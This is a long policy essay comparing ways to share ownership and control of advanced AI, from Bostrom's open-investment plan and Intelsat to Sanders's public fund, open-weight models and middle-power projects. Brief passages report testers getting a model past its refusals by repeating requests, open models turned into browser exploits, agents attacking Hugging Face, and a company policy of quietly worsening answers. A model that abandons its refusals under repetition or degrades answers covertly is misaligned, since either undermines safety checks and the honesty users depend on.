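*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting companies develop AGI but opening their ownership to investors everywhere. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares. Even rivals of the United States, such as China, could invest, up to perhaps 20% for each country. Charities could hold shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. The host government, presumably that of the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a product or training a more advanced model. A risky project would therefore need approval from both the company and the government.

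Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Having several would look much like today's industry. A government might help a single company by restricting its competitors' access to chips or by letting it buy those competitors.

Investors would need protection because a government might be tempted to seize a company that had built AGI. Bostrom suggests public pledges, laws and treaties against nationalisation. The company could also keep data centres and copies of its model weights abroad. He also suggests giving other countries a way to switch off the company's data centres. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. No country could shut down the data centres alone, but if the United States seized the company, any six could do so by withholding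 their messages.

He gives three reasons for preferring this plan. First, courts and investors already know how to protect shareholders, whereas a new international body would have to earn people's trust. Second, wide ownership would spread the benefits, and politicians and business leaders who owned shares would lose money if a government seized the company or a rival country sabotaged it. Third, the plan could realistically be carried out because it is close to how the industry already works.

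Foreign shareholding might also make a race less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' race model, when the loser gets nothing, two evenly matched countries pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A 20% stake that gave the loser 20% of the value of winning would lower this threshold to 1.07, or to 1.33 if the loser thought there was only a 50% chance that the winner would honour the stake. But dividends can't compensate a government that expects to lose its independence, and Bostrom accepts that China would probably continue its own AI projects even if it owned shares in American ones.

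### Is it fairer than a national project?

Bostrom argues that his plan would be more equal than a project owned by the US government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything.

To calculate it, line up the world's population from the smallest owner to the largest and plot the share of the total that everyone up to each point owns. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. Now suppose a fraction p of the world owns everything in equal parts. The curve stays at 0 until it reaches those people, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base p and height 1, so B = p/2 and

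Gini = 1 − 2 × p/2 = 1 − p

About 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States, so if all Americans owned a project equally, the worldwide Gini coefficient for its ownership would be 0.958. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is as unequal as if 8–10% of the world's people, about twice the US population, owned all shares equally. He makes this educated guess by raising the figure for all wealth, 0.889, because rich people own an even larger part of the stock market than of other wealth.

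AI shares may be less evenly spread than shares in general. Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million shares, together roughly 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Amazon owns another 14.6% and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), though millions of people own shares in those two companies.

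A bigger problem is that people can share in the profits without having much control. In Bostrom's example, every share earns the same profit, but Class A shares carry 1 vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while founders might get Class C. If there were 1 billion Class A shares and 10 million Class C shares, the Class C owners would receive about 1% of the profits but have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that ideally many people would have votes as well as profits.

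Anthropic's shares also separate voting power from earnings. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single share that earns nothing. In its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, the company warns that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering, but their shares have no general voting rights.

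The same formula gives a Gini coefficient for votes. Suppose investors hold the other 49.9% of Anthropic's votes as unequally as people hold shares worldwide, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. The area under the curve for those investors alone would be 0.045. Because they have only 49.9% of the votes, the area shrinks to about 0.0225, and the seven founders at the far end add almost nothing. The Gini coefficient for votes is then

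1 − 2 × 0.0225 = 0.955

which is practically the same as the national project's 0.958. In the example where Class C has 91% of the votes, it would be about 0.99.

The public has even less influence than this suggests, because the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Its four current trustees include a former head of the US central bank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

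A national project wouldn't give Americans equal control either, since the president and a few officials would make most of the decisions. So Bostrom's comparison works fairly well for profits but gives little reason to think his plan would spread control more widely. The better argument for his plan is that the company and the government could each stop the other.

### Could investors trust the host government?

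Open Global Investment has precedents and could be set up fairly quickly. Foreign states already invest in frontier AI. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, took part in a $65 billion funding round for Anthropic this year, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Anthropic completed its share sale less than four weeks after publishing its filing, though the preparations took months. AI companies would probably consent, since they would keep their businesses. The US government would have to concede much more, by letting China buy shares and giving up its own power to seize the companies.

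Critics doubt that any government could make such a promise believable. China limits foreign investment and controls its companies closely, and the United States might break its word too. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the plan is to happen, not whether it would be good. He adds that investors still buy American bonds in large amounts, so they evidently expect the United States to keep its financial commitments. But a government gives up much less by paying interest on a bond than by leaving AGI in private hands during a crisis.

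The off switch seems especially unlikely to survive. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work partly because it feared the company might manipulate its own model, so it would hardly accept a system that let six foreign governments shut down American data centres. The US government has most reason to refuse the protections that would most reassure foreign investors.

Another criticism is that the plan rewards people who have made the world more dangerous. One critic, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objects that founders and early investors would make a fortune from a technology that might kill everyone. Anthropic was valued at $1 billion in that round and $965 billion in this year's private round. Bostrom answers that these people followed the existing rules, and that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. He would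 allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but not taxes close to 100%.

Critics also point out that wider share ownership does nothing by itself to stop AI from escaping human control, and barely changes the present system. Bostrom replies that governments could add safety rules and treaties. He intends the plan for the period before superintelligence and thinks a pause would require a different one. This is a fair defence, but it means the plan's safety depends almost entirely on regulation that the plan doesn't include.

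### How Intelsat worked

Governments could also own the technology directly, as they did with Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites, though the Soviet Union was ahead in human spaceflight. The American telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellite network, which would mostly have served rich countries. President Kennedy's government wanted a global one, partly to win support in poorer countries that might otherwise turn to communism. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company in which the president appointed 3 of the 15 directors. Two years later, the United States founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia,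 and COMSAT managed it.

Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they got a share of the profits, free access to the technology, and votes. A country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States a majority.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it forever.

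| Period | American share of votes | Who ran the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary agreement, from 1964 | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | COMSAT |
| Permanent agreement, from 1973 | No more than 40% | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| After privatisation in 2001 | None, because governments no longer ran it | A private company |

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to support Intelsat.

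### Would the same design work for AGI?

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat shows countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it got more influence and legitimacy by sharing one. Weighted voting let it keep control while giving its allies a real say. It also got the kind of satellite it wanted, one that stayed above the same point on the Earth, so poorer countries could use simpler ground stations than AT&T's design required.

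MacAskill and Hadshar think an AGI project could offer the same bargain. The United States would have more reason to accept it than it did in the 1960s, because it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. The project could start with a small group of members and a temporary agreement, as Intelsat did, and offer other countries more limited access later. They think Intelsat is a good model if governments choose a joint project, but they don't claim that such a project is better than leaving AGI to companies.

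A more detailed design for an "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States 52% of the votes and the other founding members 15% between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, which the founders could just reach with their combined 67%. If even one of the smaller founders refused, the rest would probably need votes from outside the group. Allies would gain a useful veto over major decisions but little influence over daily work, where much of the danger might arise.

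Intelsat is a precedent for countries sharing ownership, but its members never had to share their most sensitive military technology, because armed forces built separate satellite systems. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate in AI, since the same model can translate a contract or plan a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this problem and suggest limiting full access to a few close allies, but that would exclude China and do little to end the race with it.

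Consent would also be harder to get. Intelsat began before there was a commercial satellite industry, while an AGI project would have to absorb, hire or compete with companies worth trillions of dollars. It could pay them to do the research, as Intelsat paid contractors, but they would probably prefer to own the result.

Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law to a signed agreement, which was fast for a treaty. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Governments would therefore have to draft an agreement before they needed it.

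The fall in the American share of votes suggests that a dominant country can keep a promise to give up control. But the United States made that promise because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink and cared most about the early decisions. If it expected its lead in AGI to grow, it would have much less reason to let a temporary agreement expire, and the other members would be relying on a country that was increasingly able to ignore them.

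### A CERN for AI

Some researchers would model a shared AI project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which governments founded in 1954. CERN pools money and scientists for research that no member could easily afford alone. Its members publish the results and don't expect a financial return. The laboratory can still produce something valuable. One of its scientists invented the World Wide Web, which CERN made free for everyone to use in 1993.

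A "CERN for AI" could likewise study questions that companies neglect because the answers don't make money. CERN's approach is less suited to frontier development. Its annual budget is under $2 billion, less than one three-hundredth of what the four hyperscalers planned to invest this year. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was approved in 1994 and started up in 2008, and an AI laboratory that took 14 years to build its first large data centre would have nothing useful to share.

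Bostrom adds that secrecy would be very difficult with staff from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic immunity. A stolen AI model could be dangerous, whereas nobody can build a bomb with the details of the Higgs boson. A joint laboratory also wouldn't stop companies or governments from running their own projects unless its members agreed to ban them. He concedes that countries might find it easier to close their own projects in favour of an international laboratory than in favour of an American company.

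Politics has disrupted even particle physics. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia end in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. A laboratory for AI safety could probably survive a similar dispute, since each country would keep what it had learned, but countries would have reason to fight over a laboratory that held the world's only AGI.

A CERN for AI safety is much more realistic than one for AGI because governments could start it with a modest budget and wouldn't need the companies to give anything up. But it wouldn't give the public any ownership of the most valuable systems.

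### Sanders's public fund

The most radical recent plan for public ownership comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so everyone should benefit from it. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in June 2026, has these main terms:

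- AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. The definition covers data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models.
- The tax would fall due 90 days after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company reached the threshold.
- Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.
- A commission would manage the shares and vote them in the public interest. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party.
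- The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, in direct payments and for purposes such as health care and housing.

Unlike full nationalisation, the fund would leave the companies partly privately owned. Sanders estimates that it would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% payout would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Sending out cheques of that size would use the whole payout, so spending on health care or housing would require smaller cheques or a larger fund.

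The payout could also reduce the public's control. Fast-growing AI companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. If the fund had to sell 5% of its remaining shares every year to raise cash, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. The commission could avoid this by pressing companies to pay dividends, but this would leave them less money for safety research and growth.

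Owning half of a company's stock might not give the fund half of the votes. If the fund took half of Anthropic's ordinary shares and the founders kept their special share, the fund would have about 25% of the general vote and the founders 50.1%. The Treasury would have to decide how the tax applied to such shares. Even in a company where every share had one vote, a 50% stake would let the commission block a decision, but the commission would need another shareholder's support to win a vote.

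*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, states that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is only partly true. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but a 50% fall in share prices would halve the fund and the annual cheques.

In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). But Congress would have to pass the plan, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called that unlikely under Republican control. Shareholders would certainly sue, arguing that the tax was a seizure without compensation. The deadline is also unrealistic. AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982,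 and separating Google's AI from its search engine is at least as hard.

A smaller stake, like the 5% of OpenAI under discussion, would be easier to agree on. Altman proposed it himself, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the fund would be worth about $700 billion and could pay each American around $100 a year. Anthropic has already put about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares are worth roughly $75 billion at their price on 20 November and carry no general voting rights.

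### Would the public become too fond of profit?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's worry about the power of AI billionaires but oppose his solution. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that public ownership would give the government a financial reason to weaken rules, suppress competition and encourage even careless uses of AI. If the fund owned half of Nvidia, its managers would be as eager as private investors for the company to sell more chips.

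This incentive could be strong. Under the bill's numbers, a new safety law that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and shrink every American's yearly cheque by about $100. Politicians would have to defend that loss to voters, who would not see the accident that the law prevented. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) raises a related objection from the right, that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could pay for them with other money.

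Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. A commission with seats for workers' interests, privacy and AI safety could raise questions that ordinary shareholders ignore. But it would have to stay independent, because a president who controlled it could influence every large AI company at once, and Trump has already dismissed members of other independent commissions.

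Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather the government raise money and influence AI separately. It could raise money through taxes, for example on the energy that data centres use, and influence AI through regulation and publicly developed models. A tax would still give the government an interest in the industry's growth, but losing some revenue from one industry would do less harm than losing half the value of a national fund.

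### What Norway and Alaska secured

Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite Norway as a warning, arguing that oil wealth has made its government slower to act on climate change and that its fund's shares haven't made oil companies greener. Norway's example is a limited guide to the American plan because its fund can't direct an oil company. The fund invests only outside Norway, owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, and generally can't hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. The American fund would own half of a few companies in a single industry.

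A more recent case supports their argument better. Norway's fund excludes some companies on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 the country's parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in large American technology companies, which made up a big part of its value. Even a healthy democracy with a well-run fund found it hard to put its principles ahead of the fund's largest investments.

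Even so, Norway has saved its oil income for later generations and spread the risk over thousands of companies, so its fund would survive the end of the oil industry. But the fund mainly invests money raised by other policies, much of it from a 78% tax on oil profits and direct state ownership of oil fields. Norway also relies on licences and laws, rather than the fund, to control drilling.

Alaska's fund is closer to what Sanders promises, because it pays citizens directly. It holds over $89 billion and paid $1,000 to each eligible resident in 2025. Alaskans like the payments so much that politicians find them hard to abolish, but the state's constitution protects only the fund's capital, not the annual payment. In 2016, when low oil prices caused a budget deficit, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaska now takes about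 5% of the fund's value each year, the same rate as in Sanders's bill, but it spends most of that money on public services and pays less than a fifth of it to residents.

Norway and Alaska also built their funds by saving income from natural resources they already owned, while Sanders would take shares from existing owners, as the policy analyst Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders replies that the companies built AI from knowledge that belongs to everyone. If so, writers, programmers and artists in Kenya, Brazil and Germany whose work trained these models have as good a claim as those in Alaska, but his fund would pay them nothing.

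## Could open models, public AI and smaller countries spread control?

A share in an AI company may give its owner money and a vote, but not a model to run. Control could also spread if more people and countries had capable AI of their own. They might get it from open-weight models, public laboratories, or alliances of middle powers, meaning countries with substantial economic or diplomatic influence but no frontier AI industry to rival the American or Chinese one. A few current proposals, such as a government-owned developer in the United States and a joint project among allies costing about $500 billion, would try to create a new frontier developer. The others only reduce dependence on the leading companies, but some of them already work. The tests for shared ownership (precedent, consent, speed and durability) apply to all of these proposals.

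### What users get from published weights

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines keep their data away from its developer, and nobody else can change the model or switch it off.

Foreign users of Anthropic's best models lacked this protection in June 2026. Less than two weeks after the company extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreigners (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone until the government relented, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

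Users of open weights still need chips. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes at least 14 H100s just to load the model. Smaller models need much less memory. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model fits on the phone, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

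Developers of open models usually don't release the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Users can therefore modify these models but can't rebuild them.

Users of open models also have no right to the next version. If developers stopped publishing weights today, users who are now three months behind the frontier would be about fifteen months behind in a year.

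### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar comparisons. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

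| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

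Open models' lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open model had appeared. With task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, a lag of 93 days means the best public model can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as those Kimi can do.

Open models are close enough to closed ones to limit what companies can charge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the paid coding work that made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work. But companies also have unreleased models, so open weights limit prices much more than they limit what a company does in private.

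Most of the popular open models are Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so they don't measure China's share of all AI use. Still, a country that adopts open weights to escape American control will probably depend on Chinese companies for its next model, unless it accepts an American one that is about three months further behind.

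Open weights have plenty of precedent and are available immediately. Their weak point is that companies publish them only while it suits them, and governments can forbid their release. The US government debated a ban this summer but decided against it.

### Nobody can recall a published model

Once thousands of people have copied a model, no company or government can take it away from all of them. Published weights are therefore a lasting check on power, but the best argument against publishing them is also that they can't be recalled.

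The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Repeating a request may even be enough. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times.

Epoch AI has shown that attackers could use an open model to target Firefox users. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each, and the victim only had to click once.

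AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so a seven-month lag would mean an open model matching its hacking ability in about November. But the institute warns that past gaps don't show whether open models will repeat such a large jump. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

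Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The case for withholding is stronger still for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

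Developers could test a model for these abilities before publishing it and delay publication until defenders have had time to use an equally capable closed model. But the US government's voluntary testing programme reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

### Defensive acceleration and a research commons

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to make openness safer, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include software with mathematically proven security and air filters that slow the spread of disease. Better defences reduce the damage an open model can do, which weakens the argument for leaving AI to a few companies. In the Firefox example, delivering the fixes sooner would be a good defence.

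The approach works only if the defences arrive before the attacks, and Buterin isn't sure they will. In January 2025 he suggested that the world might need a way to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous too quickly. Someone would have to control the cuts, which would bring back part of the central authority he wants to avoid.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, the software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski instead proposed a "research commons" in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and the latest models, funded by governments, donors and companies. He objected to an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski thought the company should never have assumed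 the decision was its to make.

He cites the internet as a precedent, which grew on open standards that no company owned. But each new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, whereas adopting a published standard is almost free. He gives no budget and accepts that a commons wouldn't match the largest companies' spending, but hopes scarcity would lead to better designs. The more dependable benefit is that scientists could study powerful AI and criticise its makers without working for them.

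### What public AI has built

Switzerland already has a public model called Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can inspect and rebuild the model.

A year after its launch in September 2025, Apertus had more than four million downloads and at least 70 known uses outside the project, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, including those of its migration office. Singapore's national AI programme adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what data the model was trained on.

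Apertus is far behind the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The Zurich agency Liip found the July 2026 version much improved but still hasn't used it for clients, partly because its answers stray too often from the documents they should rely on.

Some of this gap comes from the project's openness, since the developers use only public data and respect copyright. Much of the rest comes from a lack of compute. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, started with about 20 million francs in funding. It gets roughly 20 million chip-hours a year on the national supercomputer, equivalent to about 2,300 chips running day and night. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the supercomputing centre's announcement (CSCS, 2026) that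 Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Other governments buy computers and let researchers decide what to build. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips. These programmes are quick to start and need only the chip supplier's consent. They let universities train small models and study large ones.

### An American public option

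*The National Security Case for Public AI*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, goes much further. It proposes that the US government own and operate cloud computing, data and model development, and also regulate private AI companies like public utilities. Agencies would then have a supplier with no commercial interests, as well as staff who could judge what companies sell them. If a model turned out to be dangerous, public employees would discover this first, rather than executives with a commercial interest in launching it.

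Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers for the government, rejects nearly all of this. The proposal relies on "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he says no such people exist in AI. He argues that most of the cost would go into duplicating infrastructure that companies already have, and adds that government laboratories get their supercomputers through partnerships with industry. He considers a separate public effort to build frontier models for safety research unworkable.

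Lockwood is persuasive about cost and staff, but less so about dependence. He asks when a major technology company has ever withheld an important product over a political disagreement, as the proposal warns a contractor might. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to lift its limits on military use is a fair answer. But it also shows a danger in the proposal, because a government with its own frontier model wouldn't have needed to ask Anthropic about mass surveillance. A smaller public option, with modest models for routine government work and experts who can test private models, would cost far less and preserve companies' power to refuse such uses.

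### What AI sovereignty means

Governments often describe such projects as steps towards AI sovereignty. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define the term as the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technologies. They propose two measures, each between 0 and 1: the share of the country's computing power that it controls itself, and the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own.

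Suppose a country uses 10 units of computing power and controls 2 of them. Its sovereignty score is 2/10, or 0.2. If it stops using foreign data centres, the score rises to 2/2, or 1, but the country loses four-fifths of its computing power. A government that pursued sovereignty alone could therefore make its country weaker, so Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately.

One paper maps how a country's AI capacity grows. More AI creates demand for chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. The supply of each expands at a different speed, so the scarcest one limits growth. A rival can attack any of them. The map has no numbers yet, so a government can't use it to decide where to invest next.

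Having data centres on its soil doesn't guarantee a country control, since a foreign company may own them. Data centres are also easy targets. On 1 March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and drone debris damaged a third data centre in Bahrain.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a country can influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests. This aim is more realistic for most countries because they can influence AI without owning every part of it.

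### What smaller countries can bargain with

According to Winter-Levy and his co-authors, how much a country needs frontier AI depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the premium stays small, a country can do well by adopting open models quickly. If progress is fast and the premium is large, it needs to have something the United States can't do without.

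The Netherlands makes the lithography machines used to produce AI chips, South Korea leads in the fast memory those chips require, and Japan supplies chip materials and equipment. These countries could withhold their products, but a boycott would also stop the supply of chips they buy for themselves, and American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Brookings advises against using these products to coerce other countries. A newsletter from Forethought suggests a friendlier bargain, in which middle powers help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI. This would be difficult to enforce, because the United States could accept the help and later withdraw the access.

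Energy gives more countries a way to attract data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that getting power quickly matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million across its lifetime. At the same rate, connecting a one-gigawatt site two years sooner would be worth about $10 billion.

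Rich countries are also large customers. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One percent of that would be twice the €10 billion of public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres). Brookings wants European, Japanese and South Korean governments to commit part of their purchases to one another's suppliers. An EU law proposed in June would let public buyers of cloud and AI services consider more than price, but might not change what they buy.

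Europe's best-known tool is regulation, which can keep an unsafe model off the European market but can't supply a better one. Smaller countries can also gain influence by being useful to both the United States and China. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests that they act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that verify agreements. Britain's AISI already tests both American and Chinese models.

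### Could they build a frontier model together?

The largest joint project of the past year is Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. It may help them resist Chinese pressure, but it doesn't give them an AI model of their own. According to Brookings, the State Department has drafted a letter telling countries that they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. That wording could apply to an independent project among allies.

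Japan's Noetra, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is building models for robots and factories. South Korea is paying rival groups of companies to develop national models. It produced eight of 2025's notable models, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The EU is seeking bids for up to seven AI gigafactories.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in an interview with Tom Reed that a real attempt at the frontier would take $500 billion over four years and about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

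| Project | Size | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Computing time equal to 2,300 chips | First released in 2025 |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million, 5,448 chips | Opened in 2025 |
| Noetra | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | Main models due around 2028 and 2030 |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money, plus a hoped-for €20 billion or more from investors | First ones due in mid-2028 |
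| Leicht's allied project | $500 billion, 3 million chips | Four years, if anyone starts it |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Over $700 billion, much of it for AI | 2026 alone |

Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford Leicht's project, which would cost about 0.4% of their combined output each year. But he concludes that it probably won't happen. He doubts that any finance ministry would pay for a model with no clear buyers. The project would also need American chips, and at first American coding agents, so the US government could stop it by withholding either. The US could also retaliate in other ways, such as sharing less intelligence. Leicht expects the price to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project that began two years late would cost $900 billion.

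Even so, in *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls any sovereignty strategy that doesn't compete at the frontier "sovereignty theatre". The blogger guywj worries in *The Future's Not Set* that this becomes an argument for doing nothing. The objection is fair, because Apertus keeps Ticino's translations private even though it is years behind the frontier. In February, before the American cut-off, Leicht and Ball (2026) had argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete to adopt frontier AI well, which makes sense as long as they can still buy it.

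Europe has a good and a bad precedent for joint projects. Airbus became a leading aircraft maker because one company was responsible for delivery and had capital and binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had committees but little money and no product, and never rivalled the American providers. A joint project on hospital systems or power grids could follow the Airbus model for far less than $500 billion, and would give the US government less reason to interfere.

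### Competition law and portability

Competition law is a smaller measure, but governments can use it without building anything. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, in a case about its search monopoly. The EU's Data Act, which took effect the same month, requires cloud providers to let customers move to a competitor and bans switching charges from January 2027.

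Similar portability rules could let AI customers take their chat histories, instructions and training examples with them. A customised version of a closed model is harder to move, because it works only with weights that the company keeps secret.

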